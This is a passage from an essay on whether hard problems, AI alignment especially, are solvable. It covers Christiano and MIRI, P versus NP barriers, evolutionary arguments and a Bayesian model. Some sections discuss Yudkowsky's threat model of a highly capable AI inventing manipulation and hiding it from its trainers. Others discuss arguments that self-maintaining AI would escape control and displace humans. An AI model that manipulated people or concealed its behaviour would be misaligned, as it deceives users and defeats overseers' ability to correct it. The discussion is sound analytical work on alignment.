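If he is right, an early failure isn't very discouraging. Suppose that out of 100 problems, 50 can be solved with a year of work, 25 more with ten years, 15 more with a hundred, and the last 10 only with longer. At the start, a given problem has a 90% chance of being solved within a hundred years. If researchers work on it for a year and fail, they know it isn't one of the 50 easiest, but 40 of the other 50 can still be solved within a hundred years, so the chance is 80%. These numbers are invented, and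 they leave out impossible problems. Each failure makes it more likely that a problem is impossible, because failure rules out some of the solvable problems but none of the impossible ones.

Christiano relied on this pattern in his disagreement with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which is much more pessimistic about alignment than Christiano is. Christiano said that someone who tries a problem a few times and gets nowhere should infer "not much" about how hard it is. He had tried many problems himself, and had often seen early attempts fail on problems that then took about ten years to solve.

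MIRI's researchers objected that Christiano's proposals didn't address the essence of the problem, and he asked where their idea of its essence came from. If they had watched many plausible solutions fail in the same way, their idea would deserve some weight, but he thought there had hardly been any candidate solutions. Some things that had looked like hard obstructions had also become less clear-cut once he thought about them for longer.

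Factoring large numbers is an awkward case for Christiano, and he raised it himself. It is a very clean problem, but after a great deal of work nobody has found a fast method for ordinary computers or proved that there isn't one. He pointed out, though, that researchers have many methods for factoring and keep making them a bit better. Anyone can factor a number slowly by trying one divisor after another, so the open question is how fast it can be done. He thought it was even rarer for people to have no solution at all and then find one that was possible but incredibly hard to reach.

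If alignment is like factoring, there may never be a day when somebody solves it. Researchers would develop a series of partial methods, and people would have to decide whether the latest method was good enough for the latest AI system.

Christiano gave "at least a third chance" that researchers would solve the problem completely on paper, so that building a safe system took no extra engineering effort. He said MIRI would put this chance close to zero. He meant the fairly narrow problem of building an AI system that is trying to do what people want, which excludes whether any AI systems it went on to build would also be safe. He warned that all his numbers were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if asked again.

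By 2026, nobody had produced a solution of this kind that experts generally accept. Seven years is short compared with a hundred, so this isn't strong evidence against Christiano's pattern. For the same reason, almost no failure within his lifetime would be strong evidence against it.

His evidence for the pattern was his own experience, not a count. Somebody could make a count by checking what became of the open problems listed in old computer science textbooks. Without one, it is hard to know how far the pattern reflects survivorship bias, since people remember solved problems better than abandoned ones.

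### Rohin Shah's objection

Rohin Shah accepts a rather stronger version of the pattern, that people usually either solve clean algorithms problems within ten years or prove them impossible. But in a newsletter summarising the interview, he objected that AI risk isn't a clean problem, because nobody can state it formally without relying on intuitive ideas such as "optimization" or "trying to do something". He concluded that it is messier than the problems Christiano had in mind and may take longer to solve.

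Shah put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra work by people who focus on the long-term future. He was optimistic mainly because he expected researchers to see warning signs and respond to them. So he agreed with much of Christiano's outlook and rejected only this argument for it.

Christiano had anticipated some of this. When an interviewer asked whether the problems in AI were similar enough to the algorithms problems, he said, more or less, that he didn't know, but that not knowing shouldn't lead anyone to assign an 80% chance to the problem being incredibly difficult. He used the pattern as a default for someone with no better information, which is more modest than claiming that alignment will behave like a clean problem.

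Christiano also thought that the problem's messiness has an advantage. If alignment turns out to be really hard, he thought the most likely reason would be that every clean version of the problem is impossible to solve. A messy version might still be solvable, though it may take a lot of separate work. For example, there might be no procedure that can take *any* AI system, however sophisticated, and produce an equally sophisticated one that is safe. He said this wouldn't necessarily be very bad news, because people might still have methods that worked nearly all the time.

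Another option is to separate out a cleaner part of the problem. If someone asks whether an AI system will make mistakes when it builds a nuclear reactor, part of the question is about AI and part is about managing nuclear waste. Christiano would leave the second part to people who understand nuclear waste. Similarly, he thought the safety of future AI systems would be better handled by the people and AI systems of that time.

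These replies make it more plausible that alignment is possible, but they don't answer Shah's point about time. Suppose the messy version consists of 500 tasks that each take one person a month. One person would need almost 42 years. Fifty people could finish in ten months if the tasks were independent, but not if each task depended on the one before.

Messiness also makes the lack of a known barrier weaker evidence that a problem is solvable. With a clean problem, researchers can try to prove that no solution exists, and if many good ones have tried and failed, that is some evidence that a solution exists. A messy problem has no exact statement to refute, so the lack of a known barrier to alignment is less encouraging than the lack of a known barrier to a fast method for sorting lists. For the same reason, people might disagree about whether a messy problem had been solved.

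An impossibility proof could be useful if anyone found one. Christiano thought clear evidence that alignment was impossible would persuade more people not to build dangerous systems, since nobody wants an AI system that turns against them.

### Should anyone be able to say why a problem is hard?

Another argument for optimism begins with two famous open problems. One is whether P equals NP, or roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The other is the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

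Many experts consider both problems far beyond present methods. A contributor to an online discussion argued that if they are right, there should be a convincing general reason for it, and was surprised not to know of one. It should be possible to describe a set of results that includes everything mathematicians can prove now, and show that these problems lie outside it. The further outside they lie, the cruder the description could be, just as a rough idea of London's borders is enough to show that a house in Australia is outside them.

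The contributor didn't accept the failures of brilliant people as a sufficient reason. Such failures show that a problem is too hard for the attempts so far, but they don't explain what makes it hard or how much harder it might be. When many different approaches fail on a problem that is simple to state, one shared cause seems more likely than a separate cause for each failure.

Someone who accepts this demand could apply it to alignment or ageing. If pessimists can't explain why the problem is far beyond us, perhaps it isn't.

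One reply was that hard problems may simply require a long chain of concepts that nobody has invented yet. People can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so they group ideas together and treat each group as a single new idea. If a solution consists of 20 existing ideas, someone might combine them into five groups of four, and then reason about the five. If *L* is the length of the shortest solution in terms of existing ideas, and *M* is the number of ideas a person can handle at once, then

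rounds of grouping needed = ⌈log_M L⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. With *M* = 5, a solution of 20 ideas needs one round and a solution of 10,000 needs five. Five may not sound like many, but in each round people have to discover which groups are useful, without knowing what the solution looks like.

On this view, there is no neat reason why a particular problem is hard. Its difficulty depends on the concepts people happen to have, and a civilisation that had developed different mathematics might find the Collatz conjecture trivial. One example given for this view is Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state. Its proof runs to more than 100 pages, and nobody could have predicted that from the statement.

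The original contributor answered that this only restates that the problems are unsolved, and doesn't predict which open problems will have long chains, whereas experts do seem to make such predictions. The other side replied that experts judge roughly how far a problem is from the tools they know, and are sometimes badly wrong. Others gave more specific reasons why some problems are hard. Almost everyone believes that the digits of pi include infinitely many 9s, but proving it would require ruling out every hidden connection between pi and the decimal system. The Collatz conjecture may be hard in the same way, because a proof has to exclude every possible hidden pattern in the numbers.

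Mathematicians can meet part of the demand for both P versus NP and the Collatz conjecture. Computer scientists have proved that several broad families of technique, including some that had worked on related questions, can't settle whether P equals NP. If the Collatz rule is changed to subtract one instead of adding one, the conjecture becomes false, because 5 leads to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5 without ever reaching 1. Any argument that would work for both rules must therefore be wrong. Each of these facts rules out a large class of methods, but neither shows how far away a successful one is.

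The demand has some force, because a pessimist who can point to such facts has a better case than one who can only point to past failures. But a problem can be hard for a good reason that nobody can yet state, since explaining why it is hard may take as much new theory as solving it. The Greeks couldn't explain why they kept failing to trisect angles with ruler and compass, because the explanation needed algebra that nobody had developed.

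A participant in the discussion suggested a way to find out how often this happens. Historians could look at hard problems that people eventually settled, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, trisection and the motion of the planets, and ask what signs of difficulty anyone could have noticed at the time. The absence of such signs today would be good news if those problems usually showed clear ones, and would mean little otherwise.

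### Seeming impossible and being impossible

Pessimism about a problem is sometimes mostly a feeling that it can't be solved. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) points out that people use "impossible" to mean either that someone has a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated assumptions, or just "I can't see any way to do that." He says he had always used the word in the second sense.

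People who don't understand a subject can't think of any route to a solution, so its problems often seem impossible to them. According to Yudkowsky, this impression reflects their own confusion and is very weak evidence about the problem, because they don't know how much work will be left once the confusion clears. He contrasts this with subjects we understand, such as how stars burn, where we know that building a star from scratch would be hard. We also understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will make a perpetual motion machine.

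Public-key encryption, suggested by a reader of the essay, is a good example. It lets people send a secret message even though everyone can see the coded text and knows how the sender encoded it, which sounds like a contradiction.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is his own experience of AI research. In 1998, he told a potential funder that the self-improving AI he had proposed would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years. A year or two later, he thought a small organisation could make a start with open-source software. Looking back, he believed he had overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem he had worked on.

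This is weaker evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky hadn't built the AI system, so he was comparing two of his own impressions. He also says that the open-source strategy was entirely wrong, so the problem began to look easier while he was following a bad plan. Individual problems came to seem less intimidating, but the total amount of work grew because he kept adding problems he had once dismissed as impossible. One of these was how to make a powerful AI system friendly, which he ignored at first and later saw as extremely difficult but no longer impossible. If he is right that a feeling of impossibility is a poor guide, a feeling that a problem has become manageable may be a poor guide too.

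Yudkowsky says that most people should stick to the possible, that learning when to lose hope is an important skill, and that people can waste years on problems that look impossible. One reader went further, and claimed that science began when some philosophers gave up on "impossible" questions and turned to ones they had a chance of answering, which eventually led to answers to most of the impossible questions too. If the reader is right, a problem can be solvable even though the people working on it directly are wasting their time.

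## The case that a problem nobody understands is probably out of reach

A bank keeps its accounts on two computers, one in London and one in New York. It wants every customer to see the latest balance, every request to get an answer, and the service to continue if the connection between the computers fails. Engineers can provide any two of these but not all three. If the connection fails and a customer withdraws money in London, the New York computer must either give an out-of-date balance or refuse to answer.

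Many people would read the three requirements without noticing that they conflict, and some pessimists think most problems contain unnoticed conflicts like this. The more things someone wants from a machine, the more likely it is that some of them conflict. Suppose any two requirements have a 2% chance of conflicting, independently of other pairs. A list of five has 10 pairs and about an 82% chance of containing no conflict, while a list of twenty has 190 pairs and only about a 2% chance. This calculation leaves out conflicts like the bank's, where any two requirements are compatible but the full set is not.

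Engineers can forget this because they hear mainly about solved problems. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by the members that remain visible. Suppose engineers try 1,000 problems, of which 900 are impossible. They solve 80 of the other 100, and all 80 solutions go into textbooks. Ten of the impossible problems also become famous because somebody proves them impossible. A student who learns about only these 90 problems will think that 89% of problems are solvable, when the true figure is 10%.

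Determination doesn't help with an impossible problem. People spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines. The mathematician David Hilbert wanted to give mathematics a foundation that was free of contradictions and could settle every question. When he declared, thirty years into this work, "We must know. We will know!", Kurt Gödel had already proved that no such foundation exists.

### Signs of promise

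The best reply is that people prefer problems that show some sign of being solvable, rather than choosing them by combining requirements at random. If 80% of solvable problems show such a sign and only 10% of impossible ones do, seeing the sign multiplies the odds that a problem is solvable by eight. In the example of 1,000 problems, this would raise the chance from 10% to 47%.

Yudkowsky gave an example of such signs in a September 2021 online Q&A, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Proteins are chains of molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and for decades scientists struggled to predict the shape from the chain. When Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a superintelligent AI would be able to do it, some people asked how he knew the problem was solvable. He later mentioned two hints that it was. Human volunteers could already make useful suggestions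 in the search for a protein's shape. And evolution could hardly have kept improving proteins unless they folded in fairly regular ways, which a clever enough predictor could exploit.

AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, later predicted many protein shapes accurately, though it was far from superintelligent. It relies partly on comparisons with related proteins in other species, so it is less useful for designing completely new proteins. Yudkowsky's hints were sensible, but he picked this example after he knew the outcome. To find out how reliable such hints are, someone would also have to count the problems that looked promising but were never solved.

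A better sign is an example that meets all the requirements at once. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), an online discussion about AI, one commenter points out that 14 being even and 7 being odd doesn't show that a number can be both. The commenter thinks people who are hopeful about advanced AI make a similar mistake. They give separate reasons to expect each good feature of the future, but almost nobody describes one detailed future that has them all.

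Shah replied that he had given a detailed example, in which AI systems debate each other in ordinary language and people judge the debate. He admitted that his version was very inefficient and that he didn't expect anyone to use it. He only wanted to show that a system could have the right technical properties. This is a fair answer to the argument about conflicting requirements, as long as the example has those properties. A story in which everything goes well is weaker evidence, because the writer may have missed a conflict, as many people would with the bank.

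### Is safe AI like a perpetual motion machine?

Some people think that safe general AI is impossible in the same way as perpetual motion. By general AI they mean machinery that learns, acts in many areas, and can maintain and reproduce its own parts without human help. Their argument has two stages.

The first stage is about the limits of control. To keep such machinery safe, something has to observe the world, model it, predict the effects of the machinery's actions, compare those effects with what people need, and correct the harmful ones. Every step is imperfect. Sensors miss things, and the model has to be simpler than the world. Nobody can predict exactly what the machinery will learn from information it hasn't yet received, and some corrections will come too late.

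In the second stage, selection makes components more common if their effects happen to help them survive and get copied, even if nobody planned this. Computer hardware can work in a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people. So over a long enough time, the argument goes, the machinery will change the planet in ways that suit it, and people will die out.

The first stage of the argument is true of every kind of control, so it doesn't show that control will fail. A thermostat can keep a room at about 20°C without a model of how the air moves. The argument's proponents accept that the question is whether more control is possible than is necessary, but they haven't measured either amount. The second stage assumes that nothing effectively stops harmful variations from spreading. But computers can copy a program exactly and check the copy for errors, so selection has less variation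 to act on than it does in animals. Exact copying is less reassuring when a system keeps rewriting itself.

The argument also depends on how long the machinery has to stay safe. If the risk of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of avoiding one for 10,000 years would be about 37%. Any fixed yearly risk eventually leads to a catastrophe. But the risk could fall. If it were 1% in the first century and halved in each century after that, the total risk would stay below 2% forever.

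In 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that a proof of impossibility might show, for example, that an AI system can't modify itself many times while keeping the total risk of failure low. Nobody has produced a proof of this that experts generally accept. People who suspect one exists want funders to spend a few million dollars looking for it, alongside the much larger sums that go to people who assume alignment is possible. This seems reasonable, though the researchers would first have to state the problem precisely enough to prove something about it.

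### What "solvable in principle" means

People who are hopeful about alignment often say it is "solvable in principle", and sometimes support this only with a loose analogy, such as that parents look after their babies despite being far more capable. This shows that a capable being can care about a less capable one, but not that engineers could build such a being on purpose, or that it would still care after redesigning itself.

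One sceptic asked people who call alignment "solvable in principle" what they mean by the phrase. One answer was that a solution exists somewhere among all possible mathematical objects, whether or not people can find it. Another was that somebody has solved alignment in some logically possible world. The person who gave the second answer imagined that, for some strange reason, people would have solved alignment only if Abraham Lincoln had not been assassinated. Nobody in the actual world could then solve it, but it would still be solvable in principle in this sense.

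If "solvable in principle" means only that a solution is logically possible, it is a weak claim, because faster-than-light travel is logically possible too. A stronger claim is that the laws of physics allow a safe AI system, which is how Deutsch would understand the question. A still stronger claim is that people could find one from where they are now, and the strongest is that they could do so before somebody builds a dangerous one. An argument for one of these claims doesn't support the stronger ones, but someone who hears only "solvable in principle" may not notice the difference.

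"Alignment" is ambiguous too. One article found six meanings, ranging from AI that solves problems as its users specify them to AI that leads to good long-run outcomes for society. The sceptic suggested a minimum standard that nearly everyone could accept, which is a guaranteed high probability that the AI system's components, however they change over time, don't cause human extinction. A pocket calculator meets that standard, so the problem becomes hard only when people also require the system to be powerful enough to be worth building. They then have to ask again whether their requirements conflict.

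Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic people in the field, but he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible in principle. He wrote in 2022 that his reasons for expecting disaster concerned what people were on course to do in practice, in time, and on the first attempt that mattered. Proving that a solution exists therefore wouldn't be enough to answer his argument.

### Searching without a mechanism

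A lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations. A thief who tried one every second could need more than 300 years. But if each dial clicked when it reached the right number, the thief would need at most 100 tries, because they could work on one dial at a time. People who understand a problem's mechanism know what to try. Without that understanding or any feedback on partial progress, researchers can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and most of what they try will fail.

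A lack of understanding is most discouraging when researchers also get no feedback on partial progress. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues studied got a score after each attempt, so they didn't need a complete theory of why AI systems deceive people. Unreliable feedback would be much worse. If a combination lock sometimes clicked on the wrong number, a thief could set several dials confidently and still fail to open it.

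MIRI's critics often say its researchers hold something like the view that trial and error on alignment will produce solutions that only appear to work. Yudkowsky makes a more specific argument in the 2021 chat. He imagines training a young AI system to expect 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts, then making it far more intelligent without retraining it. He thinks it would probably work out that the answer should be 4, because the general reasoning that makes it good at arithmetic would extend to new situations better than the special exception.

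Yudkowsky expects the same to happen with manipulation. While an AI system is too weak to fool people, they can train it to stop doing anything they recognise as manipulative. A much more intelligent version could invent forms of manipulation that nobody has trained it to avoid, and realise that it should hide them. People couldn't then label the behaviour as bad and retrain the system because, in his words, "the bad output killed you."

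So his main objection is that people can safely run trials only on weak systems, and the results may not apply to powerful ones. He is open to some experiments, and said in the same chat that he had a few ideas to test on machine-learning systems if he could find a trustworthy team that wouldn't publish the results. When a critic accused MIRI of contempt for experimental work, a staff member replied that MIRI had moved a lot of its resources into a programme with many software experiments.

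One participant in the chat thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. They argued that an AI system would need fairly deep fixes to be useful, and that its designers would probably notice early if it tended to manipulate them. They also said that whether a system manipulates people depends on its goals. The comparison with arithmetic is weak here, because a refusal to manipulate people doesn't contradict any fact, while the belief that 2 + 2 = 5 contradicts other things the system knows. Yudkowsky would answer that manipulating people is useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to do it unless something else in its goals prevents it.

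Most of the fixes that Chen and colleagues tried on somewhat larger models still worked, which is evidence that fixes can carry over. But the original models were small, so this is only weak evidence about systems much more intelligent than the people who train them.

### Proofs instead of trials

In the chat, AI researcher Steve Omohundro wanted to rely on mathematical proof instead of trial and error. He pointed out that a 500-line program can quickly check all 38,000 theorems in the Metamath database. He proposed building hardware that would run an AI program only after checking a proof that the program would stay within safe limits. He saw no "fundamental obstructions" to this.

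Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would prove. A modern AI system consists largely of huge arrays of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Someone could prove that the computer multiplies these numbers accurately, but the system could still kill people.

Omohundro gave the example of a robot butler that must not leave its owner's property. Engineers can describe the robot's position and the property's boundaries exactly, so they can state a theorem about them. But he admitted that he wasn't sure how to constrain an AI system's use of language. Nobody yet knows how to state "don't manipulate anyone" that precisely. Omohundro may be right that there is no fundamental obstruction, but researchers can't look for a proof until they can state what they want to prove.

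### "Nobody has shown that it's impossible"

After MIRI published the chat, a critic complained that only Yudkowsky and a few of his colleagues thought people couldn't align AI systems built with existing methods, and that nobody had ever given a good argument for this view.

A commenter replied that the two sides might be talking about different problems. In this analogy, Yudkowsky wants to cure ageing, and other researchers say they agree but then propose treating cancer with radiotherapy. The treatments may work, but people will still grow old. Another commenter compared some alignment research to building a bridge to the Moon. Stronger metals would allow engineers to build taller towers, which would look like progress, but no rigid bridge could connect the Earth and the Moon because they move relative to each other.

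The bridge is a persuasive example because we can say exactly why it would fail. Yudkowsky's claim that fixes won't carry over from weak systems to powerful ones could describe a similar barrier, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the Moon moves. The critic is right that this leaves room for existing methods to succeed. But the lack of an impossibility proof is a poor reply to Yudkowsky's main claim that people will run out of time.

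Another commenter thought that even a pessimist should spend some time on approaches they expect to fail. Someone who believes their genes will stop them from gaining muscle can still go to the gym for a month and see what happens. This is good advice when failure has minor consequences and is easy to see. It would be bad advice for testing a superintelligent AI system, but most alignment research today comes closer to meeting those conditions.

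### Why hasn't evolution already done it?

Another common form of pessimism is the feeling that people shouldn't tamper with the human body because nature knows best. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, try to turn this feeling into a useful question. Suppose someone claims that a pill improves the memory of healthy people. If better memory is so beneficial, why haven't people already evolved to have it? Many small changes to the brain have arisen during evolution. If one of them had improved memory without any drawback, the people who had it would probably have left more descendants, and by now almost everyone would have it.

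Bostrom and Sandberg call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. The updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), compares it to the writer G. K. Chesterton's rule that nobody should remove a fence across a road until they know why somebody put it there. The challenge has three kinds of good answer.

The first is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. Food was often scarce for most of human history, so a brain that used more energy could have raised the risk of starvation. People in rich countries now have plenty of food, and many would happily burn more calories for more mental energy. The argument is weaker for a drug that lets people sleep less. If sleep only saved energy, people could now do without some of it, but it also has other functions that scientists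 don't fully understand.

The second is that people want different things from what evolution favours. Contraceptives are an example. Evolution favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, so we wouldn't expect it to produce an easy way for people to switch off their fertility, though many want one. The harm to reproduction explains why the trait didn't evolve, but people who use contraceptives are glad to accept lower fertility.

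The third is that evolution couldn't produce the improvement, or hasn't had time to. Living cells can't make diamond, so people don't have diamond teeth. Evolution can also get stuck when every small step makes things worse. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution can't easily remove it gradually, whereas a surgeon can take it out all at once.

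Time matters because useful mutations spread slowly. In a simple model, a mutation that gives its carriers a fractional advantage *s* multiplies the odds that a person carries it by about 1 + *s* in each generation. To spread from 0.01% of the population to 50%, it needs

generations ≈ ln(9,999) ÷ *s*

A mutation with an advantage of 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread. With an advantage of 10%, it takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years. Bostrom and Sandberg give these figures for a recessive mutation, but a recessive mutation would take much longer, because it helps only people who inherit two copies, and hardly anyone does while the gene is rare. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, so many people still lack it. Pills containing the missing enzyme, lactase, can help them.

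### From a vague doubt to a test

The challenge makes the vague claim that "you can't improve on nature" specific enough to test, because each possible answer leads to a prediction. If better memory didn't evolve because it used too much energy, people who take the memory pill should burn more calories, and hungry animals given the pill should do worse than hungry animals without it. If the pill improves memory at the expense of another ability, researchers can look for that loss. If they find no drawback or other reason why evolution would have missed the improvement, they should suspect a harm they haven't found yet and follow the patients for longer.

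This is useful even after a successful trial, because it can suggest where to look for harms that the trial missed. It can't replace the trial, and Bostrom and Sandberg don't suggest that it should. They recommend great caution when nobody knows why a trait evolved, but they accept that long experience with an intervention, or good results in animals, can still justify using it.

Passing the challenge removes only one reason for doubt. Bostrom and Sandberg note that fast blood clotting was valuable when people were often wounded, but may now do more harm by contributing to heart disease. They therefore suggest that low-dose aspirin, which reduces clotting, can be beneficial despite side effects such as stomach irritation. But in 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, because of the risk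 of bleeding. The evolutionary explanation may well be correct, but only trials could show whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

People can also easily invent stories about why something did or didn't evolve. Bostrom and Sandberg recognise that several plausible stories may contradict each other, in which case people should weigh the probabilities or look for more evidence. Selection is also usually weak and the environment keeps changing, so the absence of a trait is only moderate evidence against it. The challenge doesn't apply to alignment or the Collatz conjecture, because no natural process has been selecting solutions to either over millions of years.

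*The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, however, applies it to self-improvement techniques that promise to help people think better. Bostrom and Sandberg argue that our ancestors often had to notice predators and enemies around them, but rarely had to concentrate on something abstract for hours. This is a good answer to the challenge for a technique that helps people ignore distractions at a desk. We should be more suspicious of a simple trick for telling who is lying, because our ancestors would have found that useful too.

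## How much an unknown barrier and past failure tell us

The evolutionary challenge relies on the idea that evolution would probably have found any easy improvement to the body by now. Pessimists about a research problem argue similarly that somebody would already have solved it if it had a solution. Optimists reply that if it had no solution, somebody would have found out why. Both arguments have some force, and a little arithmetic shows how to weigh them.

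The calculation needs three numbers:

- *s* is the prior probability that the problem is solvable, before anyone considers its history.
- *r* is the chance that people would have solved it by now if it is solvable.
- *q* is the chance that they would know of a barrier by now if it isn't.

Take a problem that is still open and has no known barrier. Either it is solvable and nobody has solved it yet, which has probability *s*(1 − *r*), or it is impossible and nobody has found the barrier, which has probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). To get the probability that it is solvable, divide the first figure by the sum of the two:

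P(solvable) = *s*(1 − *r*) / [*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)]

Suppose two people both start with *s* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5 and disagree only about how easy it would be to notice that the problem is impossible. One thinks a barrier would almost certainly have been found by now, so *q* = 0.9 and the chance that the problem is solvable is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07), or about 68%. The other thinks barriers of this sort usually stay hidden, so *q* = 0.1 and the chance is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.63), or about 19%.

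Here are the results for other values, all starting from a prior of 30%:

| | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1 | 30% | 44% | 79% |
| *r* = 0.5 | 19% | 30% | 68% |
| *r* = 0.9 | 5% | 8% | 30% |

When *q* and *r* are equal, the problem's history gives no reason to move from the prior. The history is encouraging if *q* is larger and discouraging if *r* is larger. The prior matters too, but often less than people assume. Someone who starts at 70% and thinks *q* is 0.1 ends at 56%, lower than someone who starts at 30% and thinks *q* is 0.9.

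So the dispute is largely about *q* and *r*. Deutsch's dichotomy doesn't give a value for either. Christiano, drawing on his experience with algorithms, in effect claims that *q* is high for clean problems. *r* is easy to overestimate when success is hard to verify, because it only covers solutions that somebody would have recognised.

### When would a barrier have come to light?

*q* is high for the bank that wanted its two computers to do everything at once. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that the requirements conflict, and two other computer scientists proved it about two years later. The requirements were exact, and the proof needed no new mathematics. For the Greeks who tried to trisect angles, *q* was close to zero, because no one proved the task impossible until 1837.

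Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, looks like a field where *q* should be high. Its questions are exact and very capable people have worked on them for half a century. But consider four classes of problem, each of which contains the one before:

- P, the problems that an efficient method can solve
- NP, those whose solutions an efficient method can check
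- PSPACE, those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes
- EXPTIME, those that it can solve in exponential time

Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME are different. At least one of the three steps from P to NP to PSPACE to EXPTIME must therefore be a real increase in difficulty, but nobody has proved which. Nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE, which should be easier than proving that P differs from NP, because PSPACE contains everything in NP.

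Michael Sipser, who spent years on P versus NP in the 1980s, says in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) that "there's no road map". A subfield called meta-complexity now studies why it is so hard to prove that problems are hard. Part of the reason is that such a proof has to rule out every possible fast method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas one fast method is enough to show that a problem is easy. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur found a fast method, which put it in P.

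Theorists seem to judge P versus NP with this in mind. William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled them three times, and the share who thought that P and NP are different rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, although nobody had proved a barrier. The formula can reproduce the 2019 figure. A theorist who starts at even odds that a fast method for every NP problem exists, and puts *q* at only 5% and *r* at about 87%, will end up 88% confident that none does. One reason to put *r* that high is that thousands of NP problems, from timetabling to packing, are equivalent. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all, so people in many fields have in effect been looking for the same thing.

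Even so, this sort of reasoning can go wrong. In October 2026, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the number of steps needed to solve one standard NP problem grows exponentially. Theorists had relied on it for about 25 years without a proof, largely because nobody could find a faster method. If OpenAI's proof is right, that limit never existed, but P and NP could still be different, because a method whose steps grow like 2^√*n* would refute the hypothesis and still be far too slow to count as efficient.

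A month later there was a case in the other direction. In 1979, Leslie Valiant asked a version of P versus NP about formulas built from addition and multiplication. The usual example compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of the same products, but the determinant subtracts half of them while the permanent adds them all. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, and nobody had found one for the permanent. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent. If the proofs are correct, the problem always had a barrier, and people took 47 years to find it.

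Anthropic's proof passed three independent proof-checking programs, but mathematicians had not yet published a full review of either proof. Neither settles P versus NP, which Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) still described as open at the end of November. Experts differ on how close a solution is. Root.cz reports that Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford agrees in РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* that the results may bring a solution closer, but expects it to need new approaches.

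If AI systems keep producing such proofs, *q* will rise for problems that are stated exactly. Finding no barrier in ten years of that kind of scrutiny would be a much better sign than finding none in the last fifty years.

### Barriers that block methods

Long before these results, computer scientists had worked out why several approaches to P versus NP fail. They also call these explanations barriers, but each one rules out only a type of proof and leaves both answers possible.

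The oldest barrier is relativisation. An oracle is an imaginary box that instantly answers questions of some particular type. Many proofs about computers still work, word for word, if every computer is given the same oracle. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that would make P equal NP and another that would make them different. A proof that works with any oracle therefore can't settle whether P equals NP, because its conclusion would have to hold with both oracles.

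Researchers have got past this barrier on other questions. In 1990, Adi Shamir completed a proof that PSPACE equals another class, IP, even though there is an oracle that makes them different. The proof turns logical formulas into polynomials, which carry information that an ordinary oracle doesn't provide. In 2008, Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique isn't enough for P versus NP. They let some of the computers consult a polynomial version of the oracle and found that the answer still depended on the oracle, a limit known as the algebrisation barrier.

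Natural proofs are the remaining barrier. An obvious way to prove that a problem is hard is to find a property that most functions have but no easily computed function has, and that a computer can test for reasonably quickly. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1994 that anyone with such a test could use it to break codes. Modern encryption relies on functions that are easy to compute but look random, and the test would tell them apart from truly random ones. Nobody has proved that secure functions of this kind exist, but as Aaronson says, the belief that they do is central to modern cryptography. If that belief is correct, the hardness that theorists want to prove would itself make this style of proof impossible.

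All of this affects *q*, but none of it is evidence about whether P equals NP. Someone who knows why the usual proofs fail should be less surprised by a missing barrier and infer less from it. *The QMA Singularity*, a blog post about a similar question in quantum computing, describes an oracle result as "not at all an insuperable barrier", though researchers did learn from it why the problem wasn't trivial.

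### How failures add up

The other number, *r*, depends on how hard the problem would be if it is solvable, and often nobody knows this to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture as examples. He suggests that we are this ignorant about a problem if no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than 30% likely to contain the true difficulty.

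His model gives a problem a fixed difficulty *D*. People solve it once they have spent *D* on it, and get nothing before that. If they really have no idea of the scale, their prior shouldn't depend on whether they measure effort in hours or in centuries, and this leads to a scale-free prior, with equal probability for each tenfold range. The range has to stop somewhere, or the probabilities would add up to more than one. If *x* is the smallest plausible difficulty and *y* the largest, then

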